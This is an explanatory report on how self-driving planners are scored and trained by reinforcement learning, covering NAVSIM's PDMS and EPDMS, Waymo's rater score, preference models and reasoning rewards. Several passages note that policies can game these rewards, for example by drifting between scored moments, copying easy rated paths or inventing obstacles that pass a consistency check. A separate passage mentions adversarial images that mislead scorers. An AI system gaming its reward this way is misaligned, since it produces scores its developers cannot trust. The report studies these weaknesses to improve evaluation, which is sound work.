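# Learned critics for self-driving: how they score driving, train policies by reinforcement learning, and can be checked

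## What a driving critic is and what it is used for

A driving critic is a program that judges a stretch of driving that a self-driving car has done or plans to do. Its output is usually a number, but sometimes a choice between two drives. Some critics are fixed formulas over the positions of cars and road edges, some are neural networks that learned from examples of good and bad driving, and many combine the two. Developers build them because there is far too much driving for people to watch. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the driverless taxi operator Waymo, puts the material for Waymo's own critic at millions of road miles a week, plus tens of billions in simulation.

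### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A critic judges the driving of a *policy*, the system that turns what a car senses into a planned motion. Engineers also call this a *planner*, and this report uses the two words interchangeably. Most recent policies express the plan as a *trajectory*, a list of timed future positions, often eight points spaced half a second apart and covering four seconds. A separate controller then works out the steering and braking needed to follow it.

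The simplest way to get a policy is to copy people. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines *imitation learning* as using a dataset of expert demonstrations to find a policy that closely replicates the expert's behaviour. The most basic form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to raise the average of log π(a|s) over the recordings, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the human driver's action a in situation s. This requires no explicit definition of good driving, because the policy learns from the recorded examples.

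Driving logs hold many ordinary drives and very few crashes, so a policy trained on them learns what drivers usually do and little about what goes wrong. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a driving team at the carmaker Xiaomi, lists three gaps: each recorded scene has a single outcome even where several actions would have been fine, recoveries from dangerous positions are rare, and the positions that the policy's own errors lead to are missing. Because of that last gap, errors compound. A policy that drifts slightly from where a human would have been faces a situation slightly unlike its training data, so its next action is slightly worse and the drift grows. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) add that an expert who never makes mistakes cannot show how to recover from one. Where drivers differ, a network that minimises its average distance from all of them can choose a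 path in between. If half the drivers pull out around a parked van and half wait behind it, the average path clips the van.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces the example with a score. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and after each step receives a number, the *reward*. Training then changes the policy so that it collects more. Written out, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

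where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and γ, a discount factor usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A simulated crash now has a use, since it costs nothing but a low reward and the policy can learn from it. The catch is that somebody has to supply R.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from a group at Waymo and Google, relied mainly on imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, and added a reward with only two terms. One term was zero while the car stayed at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and negative when it came closer. The other did the same for the edge of the road. In the most difficult test scenes, the combination cut failures (collisions and departures from the road) by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. Reinforcement learning without imitation did worse than the combination,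 with more swerving and abrupt acceleration, which is unsurprising because neither term rewards smooth driving.

### Two meanings of "critic"

Those two terms alone make a simple driving critic. But the same paper also uses "critic" to mean something else, as does most of the reinforcement learning literature.

Many reinforcement learning methods, called *actor-critic* methods, train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much discounted reward the policy will collect from a given situation onward. This estimate is called the *value function*. Training the critic requires no human labels, because its target is the reward received at the current step plus its own discounted estimate for the next situation.

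A value function can look much like an evaluator of driving. The Xiaomi system uses one to check the actions its policy chooses. It samples several possible actions, roughly simulates each for a few steps, and adds the rewards along the way to the value function's estimate for the final situation. A sampled action replaces the policy's default only if its total is higher by a fixed margin.

The two differ in where the standard comes from. A value function forecasts a reward that somebody has already defined. If the reward leaves out stop signs, even a perfect value function leaves them out too, and more training will not fix this. The evaluator of driving supplies the standard itself, so its mistakes are about driving rather than forecasting. From here on, *critic* means the evaluator, and *value function* means the estimate of future reward.

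### Four uses

The most public use of a critic is to compare systems. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark in which a policy produces one four-second plan for each recorded real scene. The benchmark scores the plan by simulating it while all other traffic moves as it did in the recording. The first NAVSIM competition drew 463 entries from 143 teams, too many to compare by eye. The common score also revealed a tie that separate tests had hidden. TransFuser, which can be trained in a day on one graphics processor, and PARA-Drive, which takes three days on 80, both scored 84.0 out of 100.

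A critic can also run in the car and choose its trajectory. In *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), one half of the policy generates candidate trajectories from camera images, and the other half predicts each candidate's sub-scores for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency. The car follows the trajectory that scores best. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM competition worked in a similar way. An onboard critic has a harder task than a benchmark, which computes its score afterwards from the labelled positions of everything in the scene, including where the other cars went next. The critic has only sensor data, so it must estimate these positions.

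Critics are used to filter driving logs. Waymo uses its critic to flag poor driving among the miles its fleet has already driven. An experiment at the chipmaker NVIDIA suggests how rough such a filter can be. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied a rule-based score to the human driving in a public collection of more than 300,000 twenty-second clips and selected stretches with low scores. People then judged whether the driver had behaved reasonably in the circumstances. They marked 15.3% of the resulting 33,577 two-second windows as failures. In the rest, the driving was unusual but not wrong, as when a driver eased around an obstacle.

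The remaining use of critics, supplying the reward for reinforcement learning, is the one that lets them influence how cars drive. In *DriveZero* the reward at each step combines a penalty for serious events (which end the run), a one-time bonus for reaching a goal point, and the product of six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort. A zero in any of the six makes the product zero. The policy has no incentive to learn anything the formula leaves out. The simulator runs up to 196,608 traffic scenes in parallel, and the program must compute a reward for every step in each scene.

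### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway when another car, travelling at 25 m/s, cuts in 25 m ahead. The human driver slows immediately. The policy under test plans to hold its speed for two seconds, then brake.

An *open-loop* test scores that one plan against the recording, and the late braking may lower its score. If the next test case comes from two seconds later in the same recording, the car is back where the human driver had it, with a comfortable gap. The test never puts the policy in the situation that its own plan would have produced.

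In a *closed-loop* test, the simulator moves the car a fraction of a second along the plan, gives the policy the new scene, and gets a new plan, over and over. If the policy keeps holding its speed, the gap shrinks to 15 m after two seconds, and the policy has to handle a distance that may not appear in its training data. The test records whether it brakes hard and recovers.

A separate choice is whether the simulator replays the other cars from the recording or makes them react. If it replays them, a car cutting in follows its recorded path even if the policy has sped up and filled the space, and the resulting crash is nobody's fault. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) offers both kinds of traffic in nuPlan, a benchmark that combines 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities with a simulator for planners. Its reactive cars only follow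 the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to what is around them.

Researchers broadly agree that closed-loop testing is closer to real driving than open-loop testing, but it is harder to do. For a policy that drives from cameras, the simulator must generate images from positions where no camera ever was, and those images never look quite real. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests policies in closed loop on 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, each built around one difficult situation such as a cut-in. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the default closed-loop benchmark for policies that go straight from sensors to a plan. NAVSIM also simulates the car's motion, but it counts as open-loop because the policy plans only once.

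### Distance from the human driver

Early open-loop scores measured how far the planned trajectory was from the one the human driver took. *Average displacement error*, or ADE, is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over all points of the trajectory. *Final displacement error*, or FDE, is the distance at the last point. Both are easy to compute, and the only judgment about driving they require is that the recorded drive was the right one.

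In the parked van example, suppose a car approaches at 5 m/s, with the van's bumper 15 m ahead and the next lane empty. The recorded driver braked evenly to a stop after four seconds, 5 m short of the van. One policy plans to pull out and pass at a steady 5 m/s, which is an equally good choice. Its plan ends about 10 m from where the human driver stopped, with an average error of about 4 m. Another policy plans to brake half as hard, and after four seconds it reaches the van's bumper still moving at 2.5 m/s. Its final error is 5 m and its average error is about 2 m. By both measures, the plan that hits the van has about half the error of the plan that passes it safely.

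*Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by KE:SAI, one of the groups behind NAVSIM, gives a more extreme example, in which the recorded driver is going 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h falls another 8.3 m behind the recording every second and has an ADE of 18.75 m. A plan that keeps the driver's speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road, has an ADE of 0.90 m. A simplified version of the NAVSIM score gives the slower plan 0.70 and the swerve zero.

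Displacement error also fails to show whether a policy is using its view of the road. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on the car's own motion, without camera or lidar input. On nuScenes, then a standard dataset for such tests, it performed about as well as policies that used sensors, and it lowered the average error by about 20%. This is partly because around three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes are plain straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always right. *NAVSIM* filtered out such scenes and dropped displacement error from the scoring. On that benchmark, a similar network without sensor input scored 65.6, while policies with sensors scored about 84 and the human drivers 94.8.

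### Who checks the score?

The NAVSIM score, called the Predictive Driver Model Score or PDMS, evaluates a plan on criteria such as collisions and progress, not on how closely it follows the human driver. These criteria do not settle what good driving is. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a scene in which one trajectory moves briefly to the left to leave a safe space beside the car, while the other stays in its lane and makes needlessly little progress. The annotator preferred the first, but the extended version of PDMS scored the second higher because it kept to the lane. The camera-only policy in *DriveZero* reached a PDMS of 95.3, half a point above the human drivers, but the score alone cannot show whether it drove better than they did in those scenes or only scored better.

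Sun and colleagues surveyed how researchers test such measures, in driving and in neighbouring fields, and found four kinds of check: whether the measure gives a higher score to the action people prefer, whether its scores separate reasonable behaviour from failures, whether they agree with closed-loop results, and whether a system that relies on the measure does better in the real world. They used only the first two, which rest on human judgement, because they argued that road trials are too expensive and that closed-loop scores may themselves be wrong. A finding by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues supports the second concern. The comfort score in Bench2Drive mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight driving models, so the models that got stuck most often were ranked as the most comfortable. Agreement with a closed-loop score may therefore not show that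 a critic ranks drives correctly.

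## Scores computed by rules, and what makes a signal verifiable

Developers who train a policy on a driving score often call the reward "verifiable", a term from work on language models. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). RLVR changes an existing method in which a second network, trained on human preferences, supplies the reward. It replaces that network with a fixed program that gives a set reward when the model's answer matches the known one and no reward otherwise.

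This suits mathematics, where a problem usually has one right answer, and programming, where a developer can run the code on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. Even in mathematics, though, a model that reaches the right number by a wrong argument receives the full reward if only the answer is scored. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that scoring the answer alone can lead to different conclusions from scoring the answer and the reasoning together.

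Driving has no answer key, because a driver behind a parked van may pull out or wait, and nobody knows how a plan would have turned out until a simulator runs it. A program that checks a plan therefore has to simulate the motion, measure it and apply rules to the measurements. In this report, a *verifiable signal* is feedback that a stated procedure can recompute and check. Recomputing a score doesn't show whether the input data are true or whether a high score means good driving. In a mathematics exercise, comparing the answer with the key settles nearly everything, because the key is almost always right and the goal is to match it. In driving, two laboratories can compute the same score and both be wrong because the labels omit a cyclist. Even with perfect labels, the score can rank a timid plan above a sensible one.

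### How PDMS adds up

NAVSIM's rule score, PDMS, starts with a simulation. A standard controller tries to follow the submitted plan in a simplified model of a car, updating ten times a second for four seconds. The rules apply to the motion that results, which can differ from the motion the policy asked for. The score is then

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions do not count, such as those while the car is standing still. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road surface and 0 if it leaves. Both are *gates*, meaning they multiply the total, so a zero in either makes the score zero.

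The bracketed term is a weighted average. EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route divided by the distance that the reference planner PDM-Closed finds achievable without a crash. TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if at any moment the car would hit something within a set time by keeping its current speed and heading. C, comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits.

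| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but a little slow | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Full progress, too close to the car ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.583 |
| Full progress, one corner cut across the kerb | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The slow plan gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12. The tailgater gets (5 + 0 + 2)/12, the same score as a car that stands still on a clear road, making no progress but passing everything else. Failing the comfort check lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the achievable progress. *NAVSIM* took the weights from PDM-Closed and an earlier planning competition, and nobody derived them from a theory of good driving. *NAVSIM* also found that equal weights would have left the top three of its own competition unchanged. This gives some support for using PDMS to rank systems, though it covers only one set of entries.

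Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that PDMS gives no weight to driving on the wrong side of the road.

### What EPDMS changes

*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) argued that the original rules left out too much of driving, and added scores for traffic lights, lane keeping and a further kind of comfort. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, built on that work for the second version of NAVSIM. Leaving aside one correction described below, their extended score is

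EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new gates are driving direction (DDC), which allows a half mark, and traffic lights (TLC). Two comfort terms replace the old one. History comfort (HC) scores the plan together with the motion that led up to it, and extended comfort (EC) compares plans made in successive frames. According to Song and colleagues, lane keeping (LK) scores 0 if the car is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for more than 2 seconds, and 1 otherwise.

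The safe but slow plan from the table now gets 15/16, or 0.938, if it passes all the new checks. But the lane-keeping term can make a slow plan outscore a better one. Suppose one plan moves partly out of its lane for two and a half seconds to give a stopped lorry some room, and makes full progress. It loses 2 of the 16 points and scores 0.875. Another plan stays in the centre of its lane but covers only 65% of the achievable distance, and it scores 0.891. A plan that keeps its lane outscores the one that moved over as long as it gives up less than 40% of its progress. This is why EPDMS scored the needlessly slow trajectory higher in the scene from *DriveCritic*.

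Fixed rules can penalize acceptable driving, so Cao and colleagues add a filter based on the human driver. If the person who drove the recorded scene scores zero on a rule, the policy gets full marks for that rule whatever it does. This is meant to avoid penalizing the policy for label errors or sensible exceptions, such as entering the opposite lane briefly to pass an obstacle. According to documentation from the Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source self-driving software, the filter covers every sub-score except extended comfort and applies only when the human scores zero, not when the human gets half marks.

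The filter removes the penalty in the lorry example only if the recorded driver also moved over. If that driver waited and the policy edged past, the penalty remains. The filter therefore uses the recording as a reference, as displacement error does, but only to decide which rules apply.

The filter can also pass plans that should fail. If a misplaced box makes the human driver appear to hit another car, every plan in that scene passes the collision rule, including one that hits a pedestrian. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide important failures, since human driving is not always safe. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examines the same filter in training data, using a file of sub-scores for 16,384 candidate trajectories made to train a planner called GTRS-Dense. Wherever the human driver scored zero on a rule, the code changed every candidate's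 score on that rule to one.

### Can somebody else get the same number?

Rule scores do best on recomputation. NAVSIM is deterministic, so a policy that always produces the same plan gets the same score, provided the software and its settings stay the same. Cao and colleagues warn that switching the human filter on or off, or installing a newer version of the numerical library numpy, can change the result. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks some of its EPDMS values with an asterisk because they were computed with the code used before the official leaderboard adopted a fix to the filter.

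EPDMS also refers to scores on very different scales. The official benchmark first scores a plan made from real camera images. It then scores plans made from synthetic images of places where the car might have ended up, giving most weight to the places nearest the end of the first plan, and multiplies the two results. PDM-Closed led the official leaderboard in March 2026 with 56.6 out of 100. Many papers instead compute EPDMS in a single stage on the test scenes from the benchmark's first version and get values in the 80s, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage. A reader cannot check a reported EPDMS of 85 without knowing the scene set, the number of stages and the code version.

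### Where the inputs come from

Every rule needs facts about the scene. The collision and time-to-collision rules use boxes around the other road users, with their positions over the next four seconds. The road, direction and lane rules use a detailed map, and the traffic-light rule needs the state of the light. The progress score depends on the reference planner, which uses the same boxes and map.

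Even careful labels contain mistakes. *NAVSIM* lists missing object classes, small errors in camera parameters, and noise in vehicle positions and boxes. It removed every scene in which the human driver's PDMS was below 0.8, on the grounds that such scenes often have bad annotations. This is reasonable, but it also removes the scenes where an expert driver and the rules disagree most. The human average rose from 91 before all the filtering to 95 afterwards.

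A car on the road has no labels, so a perception system must supply the boxes and lanes. The scores are calculated the same way, but they now judge the plan against the system's estimate of the scene. If the system misses a pedestrian, NC and TTC stay at 1 even if the plan would hit that pedestrian. If it reports a car that is not there, a good plan can score zero. Because most of the sub-scores are pass or fail, small errors near a limit have large effects. A car that is 0.4 m off centre can fail the lane rule if the estimated lane is wrong by 0.2 m for long enough, and an error of a few centimetres at the road edge can reduce a score from 0.9 to zero.

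Errors affect the progress score indirectly, through the reference planner. If a phantom obstacle makes that planner stop early, the achievable distance shrinks, and a slow plan counts as making full progress. Even without such errors, the reference planner is a doubtful standard. On the official EPDMS benchmark, its progress is 100 by construction, but it passes the extended-comfort rule in only 36% of the original scenes.

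Some things do not fit in a bounding box. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flock of birds on the road, for which time to collision has no obvious value.

### Expert drivers do not get full marks

If the rules captured good driving and the labels were right, trained human drivers should score close to 1. They do on PDMS, and almost all of their shortfall comes from the progress subscore, where they get 0.875. On EPDMS, Song and colleagues found that human drivers average 0.92 on NAVSIM's training scenes and 0.90 on its test scenes when the score is computed without the human filter.

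They attribute the gap mainly to lane keeping and progress, which both score 0.87 in the test scenes. In low-scoring scenes, they found drivers moving over to pass something or slowing for a good reason. By a rough estimate from their averages, progress accounts for about four of the ten missing points, lane keeping for about one and a half, and traffic lights for nearly three. Extended comfort accounts for most of the rest. Humans pass the traffic-light check in 97% of scenes, but each failure sets the entire score to zero. It seems unlikely that trained operators ran red lights in one scene out of thirty, so part of the traffic-light loss is probably due to wrong signal labels. The official filter would restore the points lost to traffic lights and lane keeping, raising the human average to roughly 0.95.

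The annotator in that study, who was also its main author, compared human drives with alternatives chosen to expose the conflict. When the choice traded lane keeping against progress, the annotator preferred the human drive in 91.7% of 663 pairs. When the human drive differed only in making less progress, the annotator preferred it in 60.4% of 503 pairs. Judging by this one person's opinion, the lane rule looks plainly too rigid, while the progress rule was right in about two cases out of five. Researchers have tried letting a vision-language model relax such rules depending on the context.

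### A formula built on human ratings

Waymo's *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS) keeps a fixed formula but replaces the traffic rules in it with people's ratings of particular trajectories. Xu and colleagues designed it for rare events, where they considered PDMS a poor guide. For example, swerving partly off the road may be the right way to avoid an accident, but PDMS scores it zero.

The dataset has 4,021 short segments of driving. Automatic filters searched driving logs for critical events. In one test on 6.4 million miles, the filters kept 0.1%, and people then discarded about 70% of that. For each segment, a rater finds the moment when the critical event first becomes visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. Software sorts them by speed and direction and keeps a varied set, usually fewer than twelve, from which the rater picks three. One of the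 three must be a good response, and the others should show different and possibly worse choices.

Under RFS, each trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. Song and colleagues objected that RFS had no public rubric, so nobody could tell what separates a 7 from an 8. The published deductions partly answer this objection, but an 8 can still mean either one safety fault or two minor faults, which differ in seriousness.

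To score a new plan, the formula compares its position with each rated trajectory at 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated position lies a rectangle of tolerance. At 3 seconds it extends 1 m to either side and 4 m ahead and behind, and at 5 seconds 1.8 m and 7.2 m. These are the values for initial speeds of 11 m/s or more. They shrink in a straight line to half that size at 1.4 m/s, and stay there for anything slower. With Δ for the plan's distance from the rated position and τ for the tolerance, lengthwise and sideways, each rated trajectory offers the plan

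rating × 0.1^max(max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1, 0)

Inside the rectangle, the exponent is zero and the plan gets the full rating. At twice the tolerance, it gets a tenth of that rating. The formula takes the highest score among the three trajectories at each of the two times. It then averages the two scores and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose a car at 15 m/s meets debris, and the best-rated response, worth 10, is a swerve to the left. A policy plans the same swerve but ends up 1.5 m too far left at 3 seconds and 1.8 m too far left at 5 seconds, compared with that response. At 3 seconds the error is 1.5 times the tolerance, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. At 5 seconds the position is on the edge of the rectangle and scores 10. If the other rated trajectories are far away, the plan scores 6.6, the average of the two.

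Anyone with the ratings can repeat this calculation, and it doesn't require boxes drawn around objects such as birds. It does require a person to have rated a similar trajectory. A sensible manoeuvre that resembles none of the three rated trajectories gets 4, the minimum score, as does a plan that turns right when every rated trajectory turns left. A plan that exactly follows a trajectory rated 2 also gets 4, so the score doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar plan from a bad one.

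There is fairly little evidence that RFS tracks good driving. Xu and colleagues showed that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model training on rare scenes, more cameras and several attempts per scene, all of which should help. They also found only a mild correlation between RFS and average displacement error across 19 submissions to their leaderboard. These results show that RFS moves in the expected direction and measures something different from displacement error. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a new group of raters preferred the plans with higher scores.

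Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that the recorded drives average an RFS of 8.13. They made two changes to RFS before using it as a reward. The standard formula scores a plan at only two moments, so a plan could wander between them without losing points. They instead scored it at every second from second 1 to second 5. They also replaced the highest score from any one rated trajectory with a weighted average over all of them, so that a policy could not gain by matching whichever highly rated path was easiest to copy. They kept the standard formula for testing.

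### Rewards for written reasoning

Some driving models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. They can describe a scene, answer questions about it, or write out reasons before choosing an action. If the training data include multiple-choice questions with known answers, a rule can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one, as in mathematics.

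Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family this way, on questions about scenes filmed by eight cameras. A correct option earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1, and a reply with no readable option lost 2. Smaller rewards encouraged the requested format. On 5,519 test questions, accuracy rose from 73.78% to 75.43%. After training, 215 answers that had been wrong were right, and 124 that had been right were wrong. All but two of the 215 had been readable before training, so the gain did not come from better formatting.

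The reward program checks whether the chosen option matches the answer key, but not which image supports the choice. Suppose the question is whether it is safe to move right, and it is unsafe because of a cyclist visible only in the right-hand camera. A model that finds the cyclist earns 2 points, but so does one that has learned to answer "unsafe" to questions phrased that way. Rickesh and colleagues say that telling the two apart would take annotated evidence or experiments that alter the images. The evaluation program can also replace a missing camera view with a black image, and the saved results do not record when it did, so they do not show whether the model had every view when it answered.

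The average also hid a difference between question types. Accuracy rose by 5.93 percentage points on everyday perception and prediction but fell by 1.82 on hazard prediction. The paper's explanation is that the reward counted every question equally, so training favored common, easy cases over rare, dangerous ones. That may well be right, but the fall is a net loss of twelve correct answers out of 659 in a single training run, so chance might also explain it.

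Another kind of check tests whether a model's stated reasons fit its action. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model fill in fixed fields for the critical objects, the available lanes and the intended manoeuvre. A rule-based program then looks for contradictions. If the text reports an obstacle in the car's path, the action must be to slow down or stop. If it reports a clear road and no signal, braking counts as a fault.

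When the rules were used as part of the reward, the share of complex scenes without a contradiction rose from 62.15% to 97.20%, and the share of correct actions in the whole test set rose from 70.73% to 80.14%. Two annotators, asked to judge consistency and ignore the facts, agreed with the program on 96.2% of 585 outputs. That instruction was appropriate because the program doesn't check facts either, so a model that invents an obstacle and brakes for it passes. On unfamiliar scenes, such as snow, night driving and roadworks, 85.18% of the outputs were still consistent, but the model chose the right action in only 65.47%.

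Checking the facts requires something that can interpret the images. *CritiqueDriveVLM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards for format and correct answers, and adds three scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the perception, logic and safety of the written reasoning. A second VLM, trained partly on examples graded by a much larger one, assigns these scores. They cover the reasoning that answer-checking leaves out, but they also bring back the trained reward model that the fixed program was meant to replace. The second VLM stays frozen while the first one learns, so anyone with a copy can recompute its scores, but its perception scores are only as reliable as its own perception of the road.

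## Models trained to predict a driving score

Rule scores depend on an annotated scene, which a car on the road never has and most driving logs lack, because annotation is expensive. *Hydra-MDP* (2024), the predecessor of *Hydra-MDP++*, tested applying the rules to the scene detected by a perception system instead. Filtering a planner's trajectories this way raised its PDMS only from 79.7 to 79.9. A planner with the same perception network, trained to predict the rule scores directly from sensor data, reached 82.6. This planner needs annotated scenes only for training.

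### Scoring heads inside planners

*Hydra-MDP* groups 700,000 recorded trajectories into 8,192 clusters. The cluster centres form a *vocabulary*, the fixed set of trajectories from which the planner chooses in every scene. Before training, a simulator runs each of these trajectories through every training scene, using the annotated objects and map, and stores the sub-scores as labels.

The network itself receives only camera images and lidar. It combines what it extracts from them with each candidate trajectory, and a set of *scoring heads*, small output layers with one for each sub-score, predicts how the candidate would do. For a label y and a prediction p, the loss is

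−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If a candidate trajectory hits a parked car, its collision label is 0. Predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, while predicting 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11. Another head is trained to predict how close each candidate is to what the human driver did.

To choose a trajectory, the planner computes a cost for each candidate and takes the lowest:

cost = −[w₁ log IM + w₂ log NC + w₃ log DAC + w₄ log(5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)]

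IM is the imitation score, and the other terms are the predicted sub-scores of PDMS. Without the imitation term, and with every other weight at 1, this sum would rank candidates as PDMS does, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. But some heads predict better than others, so the developers searched for the weights that worked best, which raised PDMS from 83.0 to 85.7. The weighted sum is good for ranking candidates but no longer estimates the rule score.

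When *Hydra-MDP* predicted the total directly, its PDMS fell from 83.0 to 80.2, which the paper attributes to the irregular distribution of the totals. The gates make the total drop to zero at the slightest contact, and a zero doesn't distinguish a collision from contact with a kerb.

A fixed set of candidate trajectories may not include a suitable one for every scene. Some planners instead generate a few candidates for each scene, but a scorer trained on so few may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, combined the two approaches in a camera-based system called GTRS. They trained one version of its scorer on 16,384 fixed trajectories, randomly leaving out half of them in each batch so that it could not depend on a particular set. During driving, the scorer evaluates 8,192 fixed trajectories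 together with 100 generated for the scene.

The scorer worked well on candidates that were not in its training data. On the two-stage EPDMS benchmark, picking one of the generated trajectories at random gave 25.6, and letting the scorer pick gave 36.7. Adding the fixed trajectories and the random omissions in training raised the score to 43.4. Another version, trained on images rotated sideways with the labels rotated to match, also reached 43.4, compared with 40.6 for a scorer of the older Hydra-MDP type. An ensemble of six GTRS models scored 49.4. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that works from the annotated scene, scored 51.3 in the same comparison, only 1.9 points more than the ensemble, which relies on cameras. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) returns to using only a fixed set of trajectories, but makes the set much denser by combining a set of paths with a set of speed profiles.

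### How good are the choices?

A planner with a scoring head can fail because it has no good candidate or because it picks the wrong one. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures these two failures separately. Its planner generates 64 candidates, and its scorer learns from rule scores computed for those candidates during training. In one version, the best of the 64 averaged a PDMS of 99.75, while the one the scorer picked averaged 94.76. In 1.86% of scenes, the scorer picked a candidate with a PDMS of zero, which accounts for up to 1.9 points of the five-point gap.

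A scorer cannot close all of this gap, because the best of the 64 plans is picked with hindsight. The label depends on what other cars did in the four seconds after the image, and two scenes can look identical until the car ahead brakes in one of them. A scorer can therefore learn at most the probability that a plan will pass.

Part of the gap comes from training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, point out that a competent planner proposes few trajectories that narrowly fail, so its scorer is trained on few examples near the boundary between passing and failing, where centimetres decide the label. They left two existing planners unchanged and trained a separate scorer for each, with one small network for each of the nine parts of EPDMS. They added altered copies of the human drive to the planners' candidates. Some copies drifted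 towards the edge of the road by graded amounts. Others moved closer to the car ahead, with one stopping half a metre short of its bumper and three overlapping it by 0.2 to 1 m.

Adding near misses raised EPDMS from 89.7 to 90.05 for one planner, while adding the same number of random trajectories made no difference. For the other planner, the scorer chose a plan that failed a gate in 3.35% of scenes, down from 3.70%. The added examples closed only 6 or 7% of the gap to the best available candidate, so either a shortage of near misses explains little of the gap, or these near misses were not the right ones.

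How well a scorer chooses also depends on the kind of candidate it was trained on. The planner built by Rao and colleagues can refine its 64 trajectories before choosing one. Among unrefined trajectories, a scorer trained on unrefined ones chose better than one trained on refined ones (94.4 against 93.9). Among refined trajectories, the scorer trained on refined ones chose better (94.7 against 93.5). An existing scorer therefore needs retesting when it is attached to a new planner. In the same experiments, hiding the recent camera video from the scorer lowered results by 3 to 4.5 points, which suggests that it uses its view of the road. The drawback of relying on images is that deliberately altered ones can mislead scoring heads into choosing unsafe trajectories, as Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Off the Rails*.

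### Learning from comparisons

A scoring head can be no better than the rules that label its training data. If the rules penalise a driver for giving a lorry room, a head that predicts their scores perfectly will too. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-Drive*, argued that fixed formulas may not reflect what people value, and that even people find it hard to put a number on a drive. People can more easily say which of two drives is better.

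The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each drive a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A network computes r, and training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. In the parked van example, suppose the network gives 1.2 to pulling out and 0.4 to waiting. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that somebody prefers pulling out is 0.69. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.37. If the label favours waiting, the loss is 1.17, and training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. If 70% of many labels for this pair favour pulling out, the loss is lowest when the difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

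The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3 does not mean that a drive is safe. If two plans both hit the van, one still wins the comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises testing such a model on pairs it was not trained on and on the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions that often fail in practice, including that a single number captures people's preferences and that it makes no difference who does the comparing. Both can easily fail in driving, where one rater may care about smoothness and another about arriving on time.

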